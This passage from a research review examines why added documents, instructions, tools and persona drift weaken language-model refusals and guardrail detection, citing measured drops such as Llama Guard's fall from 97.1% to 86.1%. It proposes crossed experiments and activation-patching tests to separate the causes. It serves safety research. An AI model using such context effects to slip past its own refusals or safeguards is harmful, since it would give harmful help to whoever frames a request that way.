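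The legitimacy explanation does not easily account for why pages opposing the request had the smallest effect. A page of warnings from a fire-safety organisation should make a request look more respectable than a page of instructions would. However, such pages also state why the behaviour is wrong and give the model less to use, which could outweigh any gain in respectability.

The guardrail Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when given them alone, but 86.1% when also given a page. The drop was larger for pages that oppose the request than for pages that supply the answer. These results may not support the legitimacy explanation, because Nawal and colleagues put the page where the model's response normally goes. A page of warnings is a safe response to a harmful request, so a guardrail that works correctly should flag such pairs less often.

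Clearer evidence that surrounding text can change how a model treats a request comes from tests with harmful documents. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of harmless questions when most of the sets of passages contained something harmful, while Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. Harmful text can make some models more likely to treat a harmless question as harmful. Whether respectable text makes them less likely to treat a harmful question as harmful is still untested.

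### How to separate the two explanations

As with task framing, the method of Zhao and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations. The harmfulness signal at the end of the request should weaken if the page makes the request look legitimate, but stay strong if the page only makes an answer more probable.

In this test, the page would have to come before the request, because activations at the end of a request cannot reflect later text. The two signals may also be strongest in different layers, as *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found in a multilingual model. The signal separating harmful from harmless prompts peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers and pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

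Researchers could also run simpler tests on behaviour alone, for which the two explanations make different predictions.

| Change to an on-topic page | If the subject activates knowledge | If the page makes the request look legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Put its words in random order | Refusal should stay weakened, at least in part | Refusal should return |
| Tell the model that software attached the page automatically | Little change | Refusal should return |
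| Attribute the same text to an anonymous forum instead of a public body | Little change | Refusal should become more common |

Masking the subject words, by contrast, cannot distinguish between the explanations, because it removes both the vocabulary that might activate knowledge and the visible connection that might make the request look legitimate.

### Drift from the assistant persona

The subject of a conversation might also weaken refusal by drawing the model away from the helpful, harmless character that fine-tuning gave it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded each model's activations while it behaved normally and while it played many roles, such as a pirate or a ghost. Subtracting the average role-playing activation from the average normal one gives a direction, and the model's position along it shows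 how close it is to its usual persona.

They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the models were to that persona.

Lu and colleagues gave a model one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question and then asked a harmful one. The further its first response was from its usual persona, the more often it answered the harmful question, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models close to their usual persona very rarely gave harmful answers. The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

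Persona drift probably doesn't explain why models refuse less with ordinary RAG prompts. Bounded tasks, technical questions and practical how-to questions kept the models in their usual persona, and a question about a set of documents is usually one of these. The roles closest to the normal assistant included "synthesizer" in two of the models and "summarizer" in one, and both roles fit the work a model does with a RAG prompt.

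Drift might matter more when the documents are emotional, such as forum posts about self-harm. Lu and colleagues varied what users wrote but added no retrieved documents, so they did not test this. Measuring a model's position along the same direction with on-topic and off-topic documents in the prompt would settle the question.

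## Can several causes act at once, and how could each one's share be measured?

The five explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the problem. Training mismatch explains why a model refuses less reliably on some kinds of prompt. Attention dilution, task framing and topical activation explain which part of a particular prompt weakens refusal. Shallow safety alignment explains why the model doesn't return to refusing once it has started to comply.

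All five causes could contribute to one harmful answer. Suppose a model's safety training contained few documents, and a harmful question comes with five long paragraphs on its subject and an instruction to use them. The length, subject and instruction could each weaken the refusal signal a little, until "Based on the documents" becomes a more likely opening than an apology. The model then continues the answer it has begun.

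### The causal chain

| Step | Explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves refusal weak on prompts with documents | Training mismatch | Training data and methods affect refusal, but nobody has traced the effect of documents to a particular gap |
| Part of the prompt weakens the harm signal or the refusal signal | Attention dilution, task framing, topical activation | Experiments with tools and answer formats, but not with benign documents |
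| A weaker signal makes a refusal opening less likely | Shared by several explanations | Direct changes to the refusal direction, in prompts without documents |
| The response continues as it began | Shallow safety alignment | Experiments that supply the opening words, in prompts without documents |

Nawal and colleagues found that two Qwen models were less likely to open with a refusal when documents were added to the prompt. This links the documents to the first words of the answer, but it doesn't show how they affect the signals inside the model that lead to those words.

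In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied how training affects the mechanism of refusal. They trained each of three base models in three ways: on example responses, on responses with written reasoning, and on pairs of better and worse responses. In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head had the largest effect on refusal after training on example responses. After training with reasoning, a late block that doesn't use attention had the largest effect, and after training on pairs, the effect was spread over many such blocks. Training on pairs used a different set of examples, so the method may not be the only cause of the differences. They did not test whether these differences change how a model responds to documents.

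An instruction can weaken the refusal signal and make a refusal opening less likely, even when the prompt contains no documents. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice versions of hazardous questions that it usually refused in open form. An instruction fixing the answer format cut the probability of a refusal opening from about 50% to 5%. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice left the probability between 34% and 52%. With the format instruction, the model's activations were about as far from the refusal direction as they were for harmless questions. This supports the part of the task-framing explanation that concerns instructions, although choosing a letter is a much narrower task than answering from documents.

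### One experiment on one model

Qwen2.5-7B would be a good model to test, because on-topic text made it less safe in two separate studies and researchers can read and change its activations. They would put each harmful question into prompts that combine four factors:

- **Instruction:** a plain request to answer, or a request to answer from documents.
- **Documents:** none, off-topic or on-topic.
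- **Length:** for example, 250 or 5,000 tokens of documents.
- **Position:** documents before or after the question.

Length and position apply only when there are documents, so this gives 18 kinds of prompt, two without documents and 16 with them. The instruction to use documents should also allow the model to use its own knowledge, because otherwise it would have nothing to answer from when there are no documents.

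If dilution is a cause, longer documents should weaken refusal whatever their subject. If task framing is a cause, the instruction should weaken refusal even when the documents stay the same. If topical activation is a cause, on-topic documents should weaken refusal more than off-topic ones of equal length, even with the plain instruction.

Placing the documents after the question helps to show where they act. Documents in that position cannot change the activations at the question, so if they still weaken refusal, they must do so at later tokens.

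At the end of each prompt, researchers would record the model's attention to the question, the output of a linear classifier for harm, the strength of the refusal signal and the probability that the response opens with a refusal. They would then let the model respond and judge the response. If the harm classifier's output stayed high while the refusal signal fell, the documents would be affecting a step after the model recognises harm but before it refuses.

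Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar separation when they gave models tools. A harm direction computed from chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless tool prompts, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its cosine similarity to the direction computed from tool prompts was only 0.22 to 0.71. A classifier trained only on plain prompts could therefore miss some of the harm signal in RAG prompts, so its training examples should include both.

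### Controls

Researchers would have to exclude documents that contain the answer, and also check each set as a whole, because an answer can be spread across several documents. The on-topic and off-topic sets should also have the same number of tokens, so that researchers don't mistake an effect of length for an effect of topic.

The first word of a response is a good measure of refusal when the prompt contains no documents. In Epifantsev and colleagues' open questions, "I" began 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. It is less reliable when documents are added. In an example from Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Phi-4's refusal because of harm and its refusal for lack of information both begin "I'm sorry, but I", so researchers would have to read further to tell the two apart.

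Internal signals cannot replace this sorting. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds one cluster of directions for refusals based on safety or content rules, and another for refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Pushing activations along directions in either cluster increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

### When most of the rise needs both factors

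Suppose the experiment produced the following unsafe-response rates. The numbers are invented.

| | No documents | On-topic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 1% | 3% |
| Instruction to answer from documents | 2% | 9% |

The instruction alone adds 1 point and the documents alone add 2. If their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 4%. It is 9%, so 5 points appear only when the instruction and the documents occur together. This excess is called the interaction:

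9 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 5

The last term adds back the starting rate of 1%, which the two subtractions remove twice.

Most of the 8-point rise therefore occurs only when both factors are present, and the documents' share depends on which prompt we start from. Adding documents to the plain prompt raises the rate by 2 points, a quarter of the rise, while removing them from the full RAG prompt lowers it by 7 points, seven eighths of the rise.

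A cause's measured share can depend on what else is in the prompt. In Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, making tools visible accounted for 65% of the total fall in Llama-3.1-8B's refusals when the standing instructions also told the model to call tools, and 46% without that instruction.

Nawal and colleagues also tested the timing of a page fetch in combination with the page's topic. Fetching a page after the harmful request, instead of in an earlier turn, raised the mean harmfulness score on their five-point scale by 0.22 with on-topic pages and 0.12 with off-topic ones. The interaction between timing and topic is therefore 0.10 points.

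The instruction and the documents can interact in their effect on behaviour without affecting each other inside the model. Suppose a model refuses a request as long as its refusal signal is above zero. The signal starts at 3, and the instruction and the documents each lower it by 2. Either one alone leaves it at 1, and the model refuses. Together they lower it to −1, and the model answers, even though their effects on the signal only add up. Researchers could detect this additive pattern by recording the signal as well as the response.

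Measuring an interaction takes many questions because the estimate combines the random errors of four rates. With the invented rates and the 346 questions per condition that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used, the 95% margin of error would be about ±4 points. With all 987 questions in their full set, it would be about ±2.3 points. These figures treat the four conditions as independent samples. Using the same questions in all four would usually narrow the margin.

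### Restoring one quantity

The crossed experiment would show which parts of the prompt matter, but not which internal changes cause the loss of refusal. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, called a mediator. In language models, researchers often do this by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another.

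To test the refusal signal, researchers would run a question without documents and store the signal's value at the end of the prompt. They would then run the same question with documents, replace the signal with the stored value and let the model respond. If refusals returned, the documents must have acted at least partly through that signal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that documents raise the unsafe-response rate from 1% to 9% and restoring the signal lowers it to 4%. By this test, 5 of the 8 added percentage points come from the documents' effect on the signal.

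The reverse test leaves out the documents but gives the signal the value it has when they are present. If this raises the rate from 1% to only 3%, the signal accounts for 2 percentage points by this test.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the two tests is an interaction, here 9 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 3. Of the total rise of 8 points, 2 come from the signal alone, 3 come from everything else the documents change, and 3 occur only when both change. The restoration test includes the interaction in the signal's share, and the reverse test leaves it out.

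The size of this gap depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 with less similar prompts. A prompt with documents is very different from one without, so researchers should report both tests. They could also make the prompts somewhat more alike by swapping on-topic documents for off-topic ones of the same length.

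### Why the shares need not sum to 100%

Several of the measured quantities may lie on the same causal path. For example, documents might reduce attention to the question, which would weaken the harm signal and, in turn, the refusal signal. Restoring any one of the three could then bring back most refusals, so each could have a share near 100%, and the shares could sum to nearly 300%.

Measured shares can also be too small when one part of a model compensates for another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 on sentences that it must complete with the correct one of two names. Copying one attention head's output into a run on an altered sentence raised the correct name's lead over the other by 2.58 on the model's internal score. Replacing that head's output in the original run lowered the lead by only 0.29, so the head looks unimportant if judged by the second test alone.

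Two studies changed a refusal-related quantity and measured how much of an effect disappeared. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), added words made eight models refuse more often, and subtracting one direction from the activations removed 41% to 92% of the rise across the models. Random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. But the researchers subtracted 1.5 times the average shift, so restoring the original value might remove less of the rise. Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal in five models with tools, but most of the unsafe tool calls remained in four of them.

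### When restoration fails

If restoring a quantity doesn't bring back refusal, that is only weak evidence that the quantity doesn't matter, because refusal may be harder to restore than to remove. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. Copying the activation at one position from the answering run into the withholding run made the model give the correct answer every time. Copying one position in the other direction never produced an explicit refusal, but when they copied three positions, the model refused 84% of the time.

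The model in this experiment was following an instruction to withhold an answer, not judging harm, but Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with harmful prompts. A RAG experiment should therefore restore several positions, including the tokens just after the harmful part of the question, before ruling out a mediator. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that the model builds up refusal mainly at those tokens.

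### Why correlation is not enough

Attention and refusal could fall together even if neither affects the other. Documents might draw attention away from the question, while the instruction that comes with them separately makes the model less likely to open with a refusal. In Chen and colleagues' guardrails, attention to the unsafe text correlated at 0.56 with the share of unsafe texts caught, after adjusting for length. They call this "not strict causality", and amplifying attention recovered only a small part of the loss.

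Restoring attention to the question in a chat model would be a stronger test, but it would also take attention away from the documents. If refusals returned, either change could be the cause. A control could move the same amount of attention from the documents to the fixed tokens at the start of the prompt. If refusals returned only when the question received the extra attention, attention to the question would be the more likely cause.

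Even if a classifier can read information from a model's activations, the model may not use it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier recovered the withheld answer perfectly from the activations, although the model never gave that answer.

### Adding training to the experiment

Changing the prompt cannot directly test training mismatch, because that explanation concerns how the model was trained. Rodríguez and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their results whether pretraining, safety training or training with tools caused the weaker refusals.

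Researchers could run the crossed experiment on two versions of one base model. Both versions would be trained on the same harmful questions and refusals, but only one would have harmless documents added to its training examples. If a lack of documents in safety training is the cause, adding documents to the prompt should weaken refusal less in the version trained with them.
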